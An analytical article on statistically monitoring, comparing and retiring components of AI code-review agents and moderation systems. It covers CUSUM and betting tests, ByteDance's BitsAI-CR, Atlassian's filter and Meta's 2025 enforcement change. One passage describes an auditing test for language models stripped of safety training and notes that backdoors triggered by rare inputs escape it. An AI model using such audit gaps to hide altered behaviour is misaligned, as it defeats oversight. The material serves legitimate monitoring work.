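After an update, the old baseline describes a version that no longer runs, but it should remain the standard until someone has decided that the new version is acceptable. If the update has raised a checker's rejection rate from 10% to 25%, and the team recalculates its limits from a few weeks of new verdicts, the new chart will show 25% as normal.

Knowing the date of the update makes that decision quicker. A CUSUM is designed to detect a change at any time, and with a limit of 33 it takes about 59 verdicts on average to detect a degraded checker. An SPRT that starts on the day of the update takes about 29, because it ends in a single decision. But it has a 5% chance of a false alarm for each healthy checker, so with twelve checkers, nearly half of all harmless updates would cause at least one false alarm.

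Estimating the new version's rate is a separate problem, and the old verdicts can help with it. Suppose a checker had 20 rejections in 200 verdicts before the update and has had 5 in 20 since. If each old verdict counts as a fraction w of a new one, the estimated rate is

(20w + 5)/(200w + 20).

Setting w to 0 discards the old verdicts, and setting it to 1 ignores the update. As with weekly discounting, with a lower weight the estimate responds faster to change but is noisier.

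| Weight of an old verdict | Estimate now | Standard error after 20 new verdicts, if the new version is healthy | New verdicts before the average estimate reaches 20%, if the true rate is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 6.7 points | none |
| 0.1 | 17.5% | 3.4 points | 40 |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 1.1 points | 200 |
| 1 | 11.4% | 0.6 points | 400 |

If the old record kept its full weight, a serious fault would go undetected for 20 weeks. A weight of 0.1 halves the noise in the first week's estimate and delays detection by about two weeks.

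Past updates can show which weight is reasonable. Suppose that earlier updates typically moved a checker's rejection rate by about 5 percentage points in either direction. The uncertainty about the new rate then has two parts, which add up as variances:

- chance error in the old estimate, 0.10 × 0.90/200 = 0.00045
- the effect of the update, 0.05² = 0.0025

The total variance is 0.00295. A beta distribution with an average of 10% has a variance of 0.09/(a + b + 1), so a + b is about 30, which gives Beta(3, 27). The team can treat the new version as a new component with this prior. With 5 rejections in 20 verdicts, the estimated rejection rate is (3 + 5)/(30 + 20), or 16%.

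In effect, the calculation sets a weight of 0.15. It also limits the value of a long history. Even with a million old verdicts, a + b would be only 35, because the update's effect would still be unknown.

Discarding everything makes sense when the new version has little to do with the old one, for example after a complete rewrite of the prompt. If an update to the underlying model affects all twelve checkers, the first verdicts on the other eleven also help, because a hierarchical model can use them to estimate how far the update has moved rates in general.

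### Replaying stored cases

A team can store past inputs, run them through both the old and new versions, and ask people to judge each pair of outputs, rather than wait for new verdicts to arrive. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of such cases and rerunning it whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change.

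Suppose the team replays 100 findings' worth of code, with one output from each version per case, and gets these verdicts.

| | New version accepted | New version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Old version accepted | 80 | 10 |
| Old version rejected | 2 | 8 |

The old version has 10 rejections and the new one 18. Both versions got the same 8 cases wrong and the same 80 right, so these cases cancel in the difference. The new version alone got 10 cases wrong and the old version alone got 2 wrong, so the difference is (10 − 2)/100, or 8 percentage points. The cases that cancel may show which cases are easy or hard, but not which version is better.

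That leaves 12 disagreements, 10 of which went against the new version. If the two versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of 10 or more going against the new version would be 79/4,096, or 1.9% (McNemar's test). If the team had judged the two versions on separate sets of 100 cases and found the same 10 and 18 rejections, the probability would have been about 8%, because some of the gap could have come from one set being harder.

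Pairing also saves work, because two versions that report the same thing must get the same verdict, so people need to judge only the cases where the outputs differ. The same person should judge both outputs without knowing which version produced which. If the old verdict came from a busy developer and the new one from a paid rater, a difference between the judges could be mistaken for a difference between the versions.

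The choice of cases can also bias the result. The risk-based framework includes previously observed failures in its fixed set. This is a sensible way to check that known faults stay fixed, but it favours the new version in a comparison, because the old version failed some of those cases by chance and would pass them if it ran again. A fair comparison needs a random sample of cases and fresh outputs from both versions.

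Detecting a small drop takes many cases, even with pairing. If the two versions disagree on 10% of cases, a team needs about 1,200 paired cases to detect a rise in rejections from 10% to 13% with 5% error rates. With separate samples, it would need about 2,400 cases for each version. A company can easily miss a drop of this size even after running several evaluations of a few hundred cases each.

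Replay can also miss a fault if the test setup differs from what users get. In 2025, requests were misrouted before they reached the model, so replaying stored cases on a correctly configured server would have shown no difference between the versions. After the 2026 episode, Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public build of Claude Code.

### Testing by betting

Like other ordinary significance tests, McNemar's test requires the team to fix the number of cases in advance. Testing by betting removes this restriction, because its limit on false alarms holds whenever the team decides to stop. Statisticians call such methods "anytime-valid".

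A bettor starts with 1 unit of money and, at each disagreement, bets half of their current wealth that people rejected the new version. A win multiplies their wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. If the versions are equally good, the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, so the bettor shouldn't expect to get richer. Growing wealth is therefore evidence that the new version is worse.

Here are the 12 disagreements from the example in one possible order, followed by a thirteenth. N means people rejected the new version's output, and O means they rejected the old version's.

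| Disagreement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output rejected | N | N | O | N | N | N | N | O | N | N | N | N | N |
| Wealth | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 14.4 | 21.6 |

To keep false alarms to 5%, the team signals when wealth reaches 1/0.05 = 20. In a fair game, no rule for when to stop can raise the average final wealth above 1. Suppose the team stops as soon as wealth reaches 20, and let P be the chance that it ever does. Wealth can't be negative, so the average at stopping is at least 20P. Since that average can't exceed 1, P is at most 1/20. This is called Ville's inequality.

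The p-value from McNemar's test was already below 5% after 12 disagreements, while the bet needed a thirteenth. The bet requires more evidence because it lets a team check the result after every verdict.

Wald's SPRT is a bet of the same kind. If the rejection rate is 10% for a healthy checker and 25% for a degraded one, each rejection multiplies the wealth by 2.5 and each acceptance multiplies it by 0.833. For a healthy checker, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 0.833 = 1.

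The size of the bet affects only how long detection takes, as long as the team sets it before seeing the next result. If 65% of disagreements go against the new version, the wealth takes about 143 disagreements to reach 20 when the team bets half of it each time, and about 66 when the team bets 30%.

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, let a small neural network choose the bet. Their test compares an original model with a possibly changed one and needs no access to either model's internals. It works as follows:

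1. Both models answer the same prompt, and a scoring program gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, for example for how toxic it is.
2. The network, φ, turns each score into a number between −½ and ½. It has learned from earlier prompts which scores are typical of which model.
3. The wealth is multiplied by 1 + φ(original's score) − φ(changed model's score). If φ gives 0.1 and −0.2, the multiplier is 1.3.
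4. If the wealth has reached 20, the test reports a change. Otherwise the network trains on the new scores as well, and the next prompt follows.

If the two models' scores have the same distribution, φ has the same average for both, so the average multiplier is 1 and the 5% limit holds. The network must not be trained on a pair of scores before betting on it, because the average multiplier could then exceed 1.

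For teams that don't care about very small changes, Richter and colleagues divide each multiplier by e^ε, where ε is the largest difference the team will tolerate. The difference is the largest gap that any available φ can produce between the two averages. Within the tolerance, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never more than 1.

### How many samples the test needed

In the first experiment, Richter and colleagues gradually removed the safety training from three small open models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, producing ten altered versions of each. They compared every altered version with its original in 48 runs of up to 2,000 prompts designed to provoke toxic answers. The test detected even the least-changed versions in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. They conclude that detection takes hundreds of prompts.

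A false-alarm experiment compared each model with itself, using different random seeds, over up to 4,000 prompts. It ran the betting test alongside a standard test, Kolmogorov–Smirnov, repeated after every batch. The betting test raised a false alarm in 4.2% of runs for Llama 3 and in none for the other two models. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the three models. With only 24 runs per model, that is one false alarm for the betting test and four for Kolmogorov–Smirnov, so the experiment adds little to the betting test's mathematical guarantee.

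A program can easily score responses to hundreds of prompts, but one human checker working at the running example's rate would need 15 weeks to judge 300. A team could run the test on an automatic score after each update and save its human verdicts for the components whose scores have shifted. Richter and colleagues think even a rough score can be useful if it correlates with the quality of interest, but they warn that it may also shift for reasons unrelated to quality.

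A detected change can even be an improvement. In another experiment, Richter and colleagues compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a model built for many languages, on translation into and out of English. The test detected a difference in nearly all runs after only 100 samples because Aya translated much better, with an average score of 0.297 against Llama 3's 0.168. The bet on human disagreements avoids this problem because its wealth grows only when people reject the new version's outputs more often.

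The tolerance can also hide a large difference. With bigger versions of the same two models, the average scores were 0.079 and 0.123, but the test detected no significant change in ten runs of up to 600 samples. Richter and colleagues had set the tolerance to the difference made by adding examples to Llama 3's prompt. For the larger model, that difference was almost as big as the gap between the two models. A team that sets its tolerance from the effect of a prompt change should first check how much that change affects quality.

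The test is also weak at detecting changes that affect only a few inputs. Richter and colleagues say it isn't designed to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, because ordinary prompts may never set it off. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests is hard to find too, since more than 99% of the scores would come from a model working normally.

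## ByteDance's BitsAI-CR: retiring rules on precision, and the recall it costs

Deciding whether to remove a component takes more than a signal that it has got worse, and the Chinese technology company ByteDance has published a rule for making that decision. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a code-review agent with more than 12,000 weekly users. The agent checks code in five programming languages against 219 review rules in 41 categories, from spelling mistakes to SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database query.

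BitsAI-CR uses two language models to review code. The first, RuleChecker, reads a code change and writes comments, each assigned to a category. The second, ReviewFilter, keeps or deletes each comment. A final step merges comments that are nearly the same. The team can block a whole category without retraining either model, so suppression is quick and easy to reverse.

### Where the verdicts come from

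Users can like or dislike a comment, often giving a reason, but few do. The team therefore treats these reactions as a supplement and labels a sample of comments itself every day, generally no more than 10% of the output. Once a week, it uses the labels to calculate each rule's precision.

It also tracks the Outdated Rate, which is the share of comments developers saw in a given week whose flagged lines somebody later changed. A later change doesn't prove that the comment prompted it, but the measure needs no human labels, so it covers every comment developers saw.

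To build its training data, the team labelled samples from every rule, then sampled the precise rules less and the imprecise ones more. That makes sense for training, because a rule that is nearly always right provides few mistakes to learn from. Sun and colleagues don't say whether they divide the daily labels the same way. Doing so would be risky for live monitoring, since a new model version can break a precise rule as easily as any other.

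In the running example, cutting a trusted checker from 20 verdicts a week to 5 would lengthen the CUSUM's average detection delay from 3 weeks to 12. In the extra nine weeks, developers would see about 270 additional false reports. Lowering the CUSUM's limit from 33 to 25 would shorten the delay to about 8 weeks, with a false alarm about every seven years.

Varying the sampling rate with the CUSUM works better. The team could collect 5 verdicts a week while the CUSUM is at zero and 20 a week whenever it is above zero. A healthy checker would then need about 9 verdicts a week on average, and the team would detect a degraded one in about 4 weeks. With a constant 9 verdicts a week, detection would take between 6 and 7 weeks.

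### The two-measure rule

ByteDance assesses each rule over 14 days against a precision of 65% and an Outdated Rate of 25%, each give or take 5 percentage points. If a rule's precision is low, the team collects the rule's comments to retrain the model. If its precision is high but its Outdated Rate is low, meaning developers consistently leave the flagged code unchanged, the team considers retiring the rule.

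The second measure catches rules that are correct but unwanted. For example, one rule warns about "magic numbers", numbers written directly into code without a name to explain them. A user disliked one of its comments, about the number 100, although the comment followed the coding standard. Precision alone would give the team no reason to remove that rule.

Fourteen days is too short for many rules, though. Estimating a precision of 65% to within 5 points at 95% confidence takes about 350 labelled comments, and estimating an Outdated Rate of 25% equally closely takes about 290 comments.

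The published shares and rates for each category suggest a total of about 31,000 comments. SQL injection accounts for 0.08% of these, and its Outdated Rate of 11.54% matches 3 changes in 26 comments. Sun and colleagues don't say what period the comments cover, but if it was a fortnight and the team labelled 10% of the output, only two categories would have reached 350 labels: magic numbers and null pointer errors (code that tries to use a missing value). SQL injection would have had two or three. Categories average about five rules each, so a rare rule could easily have had none.

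Three labels are too few to support a decision. If a rule needs at least two favourable labels to pass, one that is right 80% of the time fails in about one fortnight in ten, and one that is right half the time passes in half of all fortnights. The Outdated Rate uses more data, but the exact 95% interval for 3 changes out of 26 still extends from 2.4% to 30.2%. So although SQL injection comments looked far below the limit, their true rate could have been on target.

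Some rules are cited even less often than this. In *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) followed 464 rules at the Japanese company GA technologies for 65 days. Excluding comments it withheld, the review agent produced 885 that cited one of these rules, an average of 0.4 per rule per fortnight, before anyone had judged them. The agent never cited 205 of the rules, and it's impossible to tell from its records whether the relevant code never came up or the agent failed to look up the rule. A team with rules like these should wait for a minimum number of verdicts instead of a fixed number of days, or pool the rare rules in a hierarchical model.

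The two measures also don't account for how serious a problem is. Developers changed the flagged code after 31.5% of comments about spelling mistakes, which take seconds to fix, but after only 17.9% of those about incorrect handling of parallel operations. If ByteDance had strictly applied a 20% minimum to whole categories, it would have removed 18 of the 41 categories, including SQL injection and resource leaks.

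### What happened after the removals

Sun and colleagues report 18 weeks of results for Go, one of ByteDance's main languages. In the first ten weeks, the Outdated Rate stayed at around 15% even though precision improved. It rose to about 20% after the team expanded the set to 73 rules. In week 14 the team began removing rules that did badly on the two measures, and by week 18 the rate had reached 26.7%. The rate for comments by human reviewers at ByteDance is 35% to 46%.

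The removals probably helped, but these figures can't show by how much. The team evaluated and adjusted the system every week, so other improvements could have raised the rate, and the team had no comparison group of developers who kept the old rules.

Even with everything else constant, removing rules whose comments rarely lead to changes would raise the Outdated Rate without improving the remaining comments. If 200 of 1,000 comments lead to changes, the rate is 20%. Removing rules that produced 300 of the comments but only 15 of the changes leaves 185 changes from 700 comments, a rate of 26.4%. Developers benefit from having 285 fewer comments to ignore, but they also make 15 fewer changes, and the rate alone isn't enough to judge whether that exchange is worthwhile.

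### What the filter deleted

ReviewFilter makes a similar trade-off on individual comments, and Sun and colleagues measured its effect on recall. They ran the system on 1,397 stored cases, 767 of which contained a known violation, and had a language model judge whether each comment matched the known problem. Adding the filter raised precision from 57.0% to 65.6% and lowered recall from 45.5% to 39.8%. For code defects, such as logic errors and null pointers, recall fell from 43.7% to 33.8%.

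The paper's text gives precision figures of 54.5% and 67.1% for this comparison, which differ from those in its table. The table's figures are easier to trust because they convert exactly into whole numbers of comments.

| Kind of problem | Correct comments without filter | Correct comments with filter | Wrong comments without filter | Wrong comments with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code defects | 132 | 102 | 113 | 46 |
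| Maintainability | 179 | 166 | 129 | 95 |
| Security | 20 | 19 | 14 | 12 |
| Performance | 18 | 18 | 7 | 7 |
| All | 349 | 305 | 263 | 160 |

The filter deleted 103 wrong comments and 44 correct ones, so it is worth having if a correct comment does less than 2.3 times as much good as a wrong one does harm. That may well be true of a comment about an unclear variable name, but it's doubtful for one about a bug that could reach customers. Most of the correct comments the filter deleted were about bugs. It deleted 23% of the correct comments about code defects, compared with 7% of those about maintainability. Users' verdicts would reflect only the gain in precision, since users never see the deleted comments.

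The team also favored precision when choosing a filter. It tested three versions on 400 comments and chose the one with the highest precision, 77%, although that version kept only 69% of the correct comments. A version that answered yes or no without giving reasons was just as fast and kept 77.5% of the correct comments, but its precision was 63%. A third version, which reasoned before answering, kept 81.8% but took 31 seconds per comment instead of 1.7.

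Google's AutoCommenter at first showed only predictions with a confidence score of at least 0.98. Vijayvergiya and colleagues checked several hundred results by hand and found that about 80% of the predictions below that threshold were correct. The model tended to score some guidelines higher than others whether or not its predictions were right, so a single threshold let through a narrow range of comments. Setting a separate threshold for each programming language didn't solve this, and the team eventually set one for each guideline page.

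Not all of these hidden predictions were worth showing, but checking them takes little work. If a team stores the predictions it suppresses and judges 100 chosen at random, it can estimate the share that is correct to within about 8 points when that share is near 80%. The sample excludes problems that no component reported, so those require a separate estimate of recall.

### A filter trained on developers' reactions

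*RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that posted more than 54,000 comments over a year on the code of Atlassian, the company that makes Jira. Two checks filter the agent's comments. In one, a language model judges whether a comment fits the code change. In the other, a small model trained on over 50,000 past comments predicts whether developers will change the code in response. The small model made the agent's comments much more like those of human reviewers, while the language model's check made little difference.

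Developers rarely clicked the rating buttons, so Atlassian, like ByteDance, mainly measures whether the code changed. In one week of July 2025, 38.7% of the agent's comments led to a change, compared with 44.5% of comments by people. These figures aren't directly comparable with ByteDance's, because the two companies count changes differently.

Atlassian can hide a rule's bad comments and keep its good ones, whereas retiring the rule removes both. But Tantithamthavorn and colleagues didn't measure how many real defects the agent missed. Their closest test used 1,468 past pull requests that human reviewers had commented on. The agent made at least one comment matching a reviewer's on only 7% of them. Many of its other comments may have been useful, but it missed most of what the reviewers had raised.

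Atlassian describes this trade-off in an undated engineering post. Its earlier filters, some of which selected comments by category, improved precision "albeit giving up recall". The post also shows that a filter can degrade like any other component. When Atlassian extended the agent from a limited set of repositories to all of them, the share of comments that led to a change fell from about 40% to about 33%. It recovered after the team retrained the filter on 53,000 comments instead of 10,000.

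A comment that the filter hides can't lead to a code change, so if the filter is retrained only on posted comments, its training data contain no examples of comments that an earlier version was wrong to hide. Posting a small random share of the low-scoring comments would provide the missing data.

### Retiring the only source of a finding

Overall precision is a poor guide to whether a component should be retired, because removing the least precise component always raises it. In the running example, suppose eleven checkers are healthy and the twelfth is degraded. Only the twelfth looks for race conditions, which are bugs that depend on the timing of parallel operations. Each checker reports 200 findings a week, and the code contains 300 real problems of each kind.

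| | With the race-condition checker | After retiring it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the agent | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| True reports a week | 2,130 | 1,980 |
| Recall, all problems | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| Recall, race conditions | 50% | 0% |

A dashboard of verdicts would show only the small rise in precision, although the agent would no longer find any race conditions.

Security scanners provide a real example. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on 20 web applications with 108 known vulnerabilities. Snyk Code, a conventional static analyser, reported 425 findings, of which 89 matched a known vulnerability. That is a precision of 20.9%, compared with 74.6% for a security review by Anthropic's Claude Code running the Opus 5 model. A team using both with a 65% minimum precision would drop Snyk Code, even though it found 10 vulnerabilities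 that none of the other six comparable configurations found.

All the authors work for Snyk, and the 10 falls to 5 under a looser matching rule. The precision figure is also misleadingly low, because most of the unmatched findings were of kinds the benchmark doesn't score, such as hardcoded passwords. Among the kinds it does score, Snyk Code's precision was 69%. A team that checks findings against an incomplete list of problems can end up retiring a component for finding things that aren't on the list.

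A prompt can have the same effect as retiring a rule. The prompt for Claude Code's built-in security review excludes one class of vulnerability and limits reports of two others to very high-confidence findings. Opus 5 found 9 of the 20 known vulnerabilities in those classes with this prompt, and 16 with a general audit prompt. For most other kinds of vulnerability, the results were similar, with 69 of 78 found using one prompt and 71 using the other. Tal and colleagues ran each prompt only once, about a month apart, so part of the gap could be due to chance or a change in the model service.

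Before retiring a component, a team should therefore count the accepted findings that only that component reported. If other checkers had also caught 120 of the 150 race conditions, retiring this one would lose only 30 true reports a week and remove 50 false ones. If they had caught none, the team should repair the checker or find a replacement before retiring it.

### The case for putting precision first

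Sun and colleagues prioritize precision over recall partly because recall is hard to measure, since some defects appear only after long use. They also found, as Uber's team did, that developers ignore a noisy tool, and that wrong comments early on damage trust. Vijayvergiya and colleagues warn that even a few bad experiences can erode trust.

Retiring the race-condition checker cuts true reports from 2,130 to 1,980 a week. To read as many true reports as before, developers would have to read a 7.6% larger share of the remaining comments, for example 75.3% instead of 70%. It seems plausible that they would read that much more of a quieter tool's output. ByteDance's filter removes a larger share of correct comments, so developers would have to read a 14% larger share of what remains, or 29% larger for code defects alone.

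The published results don't show whether ByteDance got an increase of that size. About 48% of users were still using the system after eight weeks, and 74.5% of the 137 people surveyed were positive about it, but there is no comparison with users who saw unfiltered comments. The argument is most convincing for a new tool that makes many wrong comments, as this one did at first, with precision around 25%. Once precision is high, each further cut removes more correct comments for every wrong one, and there is less distrust to prevent. A team could test the effect by turning the filter off for a random group of developers and comparing how many real problems are fixed with and without it.

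A better tool can also improve precision and recall at once. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 review tools on public code, judging their comments by what developers did afterwards. The most precise tool, Cubic, also had the third-highest recall. CodeRabbit had the highest recall but was not among the five most precise. Zhang and colleagues still expect that when any one tool makes more comments, developers will ignore more of them.

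Ranking is an alternative to deleting. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested review agents on 1,000 changes to open-source code, each containing a human-confirmed bug. The best agent included the bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of cases. Agents ranked well, placing 89% of the bugs they found among their first three findings. The standard prompt was to report only important problems. Asking instead for a more thorough search, with the findings ranked by severity, improved detection by up to 5.8% for about 10% more cost.

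By ranking findings, a team can limit what developers see without removing any rules. A checker for rare but serious bugs could stay in the agent despite poor precision, with only its most severe findings near the top. Developers would give few verdicts on lower-ranked findings, so the team would have to judge a sample of them itself.

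## Meta's 2025 enforcement change: measuring what is missed

ByteDance's filter raised precision and lowered recall, but users' verdicts could show only the gain in precision. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made a similar trade on a much larger scale in January 2025. It had been removing millions of posts and comments a day and estimated that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) lists the changes. Automated systems kept looking for illegal and high-severity content, but for less severe violations Meta relied more on users to report a post first. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes while it worked on them, and it required more confidence before removing anything, in some cases with several layers of review.

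Enforcement mistakes in the United States halved by the end of March 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the total reduction at more than 75%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the first worldwide precision figures, over 90% for removals on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and about 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

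In the running example, a team could get the same result from a healthy checker by raising its confidence threshold. Suppose the checker then reports 95 findings a week instead of 200.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True reports | 180 | 90 |
| False reports | 20 | 5 |
| Rejection rate | 10% | 5.3% |
| Misses | 120 | 210 |
| Recall | 60% | 30% |

False reports fall by 75%, as Meta's US mistakes did, and the rejection rate nearly halves. A CUSUM set to detect a rise in rejections would not signal, even though the checker misses 90 more real problems every week. Meta hasn't published its recall, so nobody outside the company can fill in the last two rows of this table for Facebook.

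### Why appeals can't show the loss

People can appeal when Meta removes their posts, and Meta restores some of those posts. In early 2025, removals, appeals and restorations all fell. More accurate enforcement would reduce all three, but removing fewer posts would also reduce appeals and restorations, even if accuracy stayed the same. SMEX, a digital-rights group, argues that mistakes fell partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations.

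Some arithmetic supports that. If 15% of removals were mistakes before the change and 10% were afterwards, mistakes would fall by only a third with the same number of removals. For mistakes to fall by 75%, removals would also have to drop by more than 60%. This assumes that the United States resembles the rest of the world, which Meta's reports don't establish.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label a sample of removed content, sometimes with two people per item and a third to settle disagreements. Posts that stayed up never enter the sample, so measuring precision more carefully doesn't help measure what was missed.

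Some appeals do concern posts that Meta left up. In April 2025 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, required Meta to take down three Facebook posts that had advocated violence against immigrants during the British riots of 2024. Cases like these prove that misses exist, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because they come only from posts that somebody noticed, reported and pursued.

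### Sampling what people see

Meta measures what it misses by prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to violating content. The company draws a sample of views and labels whether each was of violating content (Facebook, 2019). A post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than one seen once. The measure covers posts that nobody detected, posts that Meta found too late or was still reviewing, and posts that it reviewed and wrongly left up.

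Meta had earlier publicised its proactive rate, the percentage of the content it acted on that it had found before users reported it. The rate for hate speech was above 97% when Facebook (2021) acknowledged that it doesn't show what the company is missing. If a system finds ten violating posts before any user reports them and never acts on a thousand others, its proactive rate is 100%.

Because violations are rare, measuring their prevalence takes many labels. Estimating a rate near 0.065% to within 0.005 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about a million labelled views if every view is equally likely to be sampled.

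Meta reported little change in the prevalence of most kinds of violation after January 2025. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose much more over the following year and a half.

| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation of the change |
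|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and labelling |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta attributed the rise in the second quarter of 2025 entirely to its changes to reduce mistakes, and said it had since taken steps to limit the rise. This attribution is the clearest evidence in its reports that the new policy let more violating content through.

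Labelling is a plausible explanation for part of the rise because the measure is very sensitive to it. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless view in 2,000 as violating, measured prevalence rises by 0.05 percentage points, which is most of the 2024 figure. Better training had already raised the measured value once, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that AI would help measure prevalence from the next reports onwards, so the 2026 figures may reflect another change of method. A team that changes its labelling instructions should relabel some of the old sample under the new ones to see how much of a rise comes from the labels.

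### Meta's reading and its critics'

Meta says it made far fewer mistakes while prevalence stayed low. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, had forecast 277 million more harmful posts a year, as NYU Tandon's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says* reports. In June 2026 the group published a study of nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives in the six months before and after the change. Abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen*.

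But the total number of comments in the sample also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, as Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* notes. Meta had started recommending political content more actively. The change in the rates therefore differs from the change in the counts.

| Kind of comment | Number before | Number after | Share before | Share after |
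|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 0.08% | 0.14% |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 0.31% | 0.54% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 0.71% | 0.71% |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 1.1% | 1.4% |

The share of threats and hate rose by about two thirds, while the share of bullying didn't change. The raw counts matter more to a politician reading the comments, but the shares are a fairer measure of enforcement. The shares could also have risen because angrier people joined the discussions. The AI models that classified the comments were right about 79% of the time, which makes the smaller differences even less certain.

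Meta replied that its own data showed stable hate-speech prevalence throughout 2025. Both findings could be true, because comments on 100 politicians' posts are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook. The Oversight Board raises a similar concern about countries in crisis in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*. It says Meta announced the changes "hastily" and asks the company to assess whether less automated detection could have uneven effects around the world, which a global average can't show. Prevalence also omits some violations. For bullying, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts only cases that a reviewer can judge without deeper context.

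Stable prevalence doesn't show that recall was stable. If users post 1,000 violating items and Meta catches 900 before anyone sees them, 100 get through. If users later post 500 and Meta catches 400, 100 still get through, but recall has fallen from 90% to 80%. Prevalence can also double at constant recall if people post twice as much violating content.

Prevalence may also be too coarse to show a change of this size. Ynetnews reports that Meta automatically removed 35 million items in the six months before the change and 17.2 million in the six months after. Facebook and Instagram users post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, so the drop of 17.8 million removals is less than 0.005% of what they posted. If those 17.8 million items got an average number of views, leaving them all up would raise prevalence by less than half the width of the ranges Meta publishes. Halving automatic removals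 could therefore leave most of the published figures unchanged, even if all the missing removals would have been correct.

Meta could have measured the loss more directly by running the old systems in the background and labelling a sample of what they would have removed. The method is the same as judging a sample of a checker's suppressed findings.

### Recall from a sample of unreported items

A background run of the old version shows only what the new version has lost. To estimate recall itself, somebody has to look at code that no version reported. The team first needs a unit that a person can judge, such as one changed function. Let T be the number of true reports and U the number of unreported items. If people check m of the unreported items, chosen at random, and find k misses, then about U × k/m misses exist in total, and

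recall ≈ T / (T + U × k/m).

Suppose the healthy checker leaves 10,000 functions a week unreported, and 120 of them contain a problem it should have found. A sample of 300 would contain 3.6 misses on average. If people find 4, they would estimate 133 misses in total and a recall of 180/313, or 57%. That is close to the true 60%, but the exact 95% interval for 4 misses in 300 runs from 0.36% to 3.4%, so recall could be anywhere from 35% to 83%.

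Finding no misses at all is less reassuring than it sounds. Take a component with 90 correct reports and 10,000 unreported items, of which people check 300 and find nothing. The formula gives a recall of 100%. To find the highest miss rate q that is still plausible, set the chance of an empty sample to 5%:

(1 − q)³⁰⁰ = 0.05.

This gives q = 0.99%. A handy approximation, the rule of three, is 3/m, here 1%. Up to about 100 of the unreported items may still be misses, so the 95% lower bound on recall is

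90 / (90 + 100) = 47%.

Raising the bound to 80% would require people to check about 1,330 items without finding a miss.

The 47% bound on recall is too optimistic if the 90 correct reports are an estimate. Suppose the component made 100 reports and people accepted 18 of the 20 they judged. The exact interval given earlier for 2 rejections in 20 allows a rejection rate of up to 31.7%, so as few as 68 of the reports may be correct. The bound on recall then falls to 68/168, or about 41%. The limit on the rejection rate has a 2.5% chance of being wrong and the limit on misses has a 5% chance, so the combined bound has a confidence of at least 92.5%.

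The people checking the sample also miss problems. If they notice only two thirds of them, 300 checks count as only about 200, the limit on misses rises to 150, and the bound for 90 correct reports drops to 38%. Checkers can also mark sound functions as faulty, which inflates the estimate of misses. Doing so for 1% of sound functions would add about 100 false misses, so a second person should confirm every miss.

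### Sampling where misses are likely

Most of the 300 checks in a simple random sample go to code with nothing wrong in it. A team can often guess where misses are more common, for example in large changes or in files with a history of bugs. Suppose the team classes 1,000 of the 10,000 unreported functions as risky, and these contain 96 of the 120 misses. The team checks 150 of the risky functions and 150 of the other 9,000.

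The estimate has to correct for the uneven sampling. Each miss found among the risky functions counts as 1,000/150, or about 6.7, misses, and each one found among the rest counts as 60. In general, an item sampled with probability π counts as 1/π items. On average, each miss then contributes π × 1/π = 1 to the estimate, whatever π is, so the estimate is unbiased even if the team guessed poorly about risk.

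If the guesses are good, the estimate is also more precise. The standard error of the estimated number of misses is 63 with simple random sampling and 45 with the 150/150 split. Simple random sampling would need a sample of almost 600 to match that precision.

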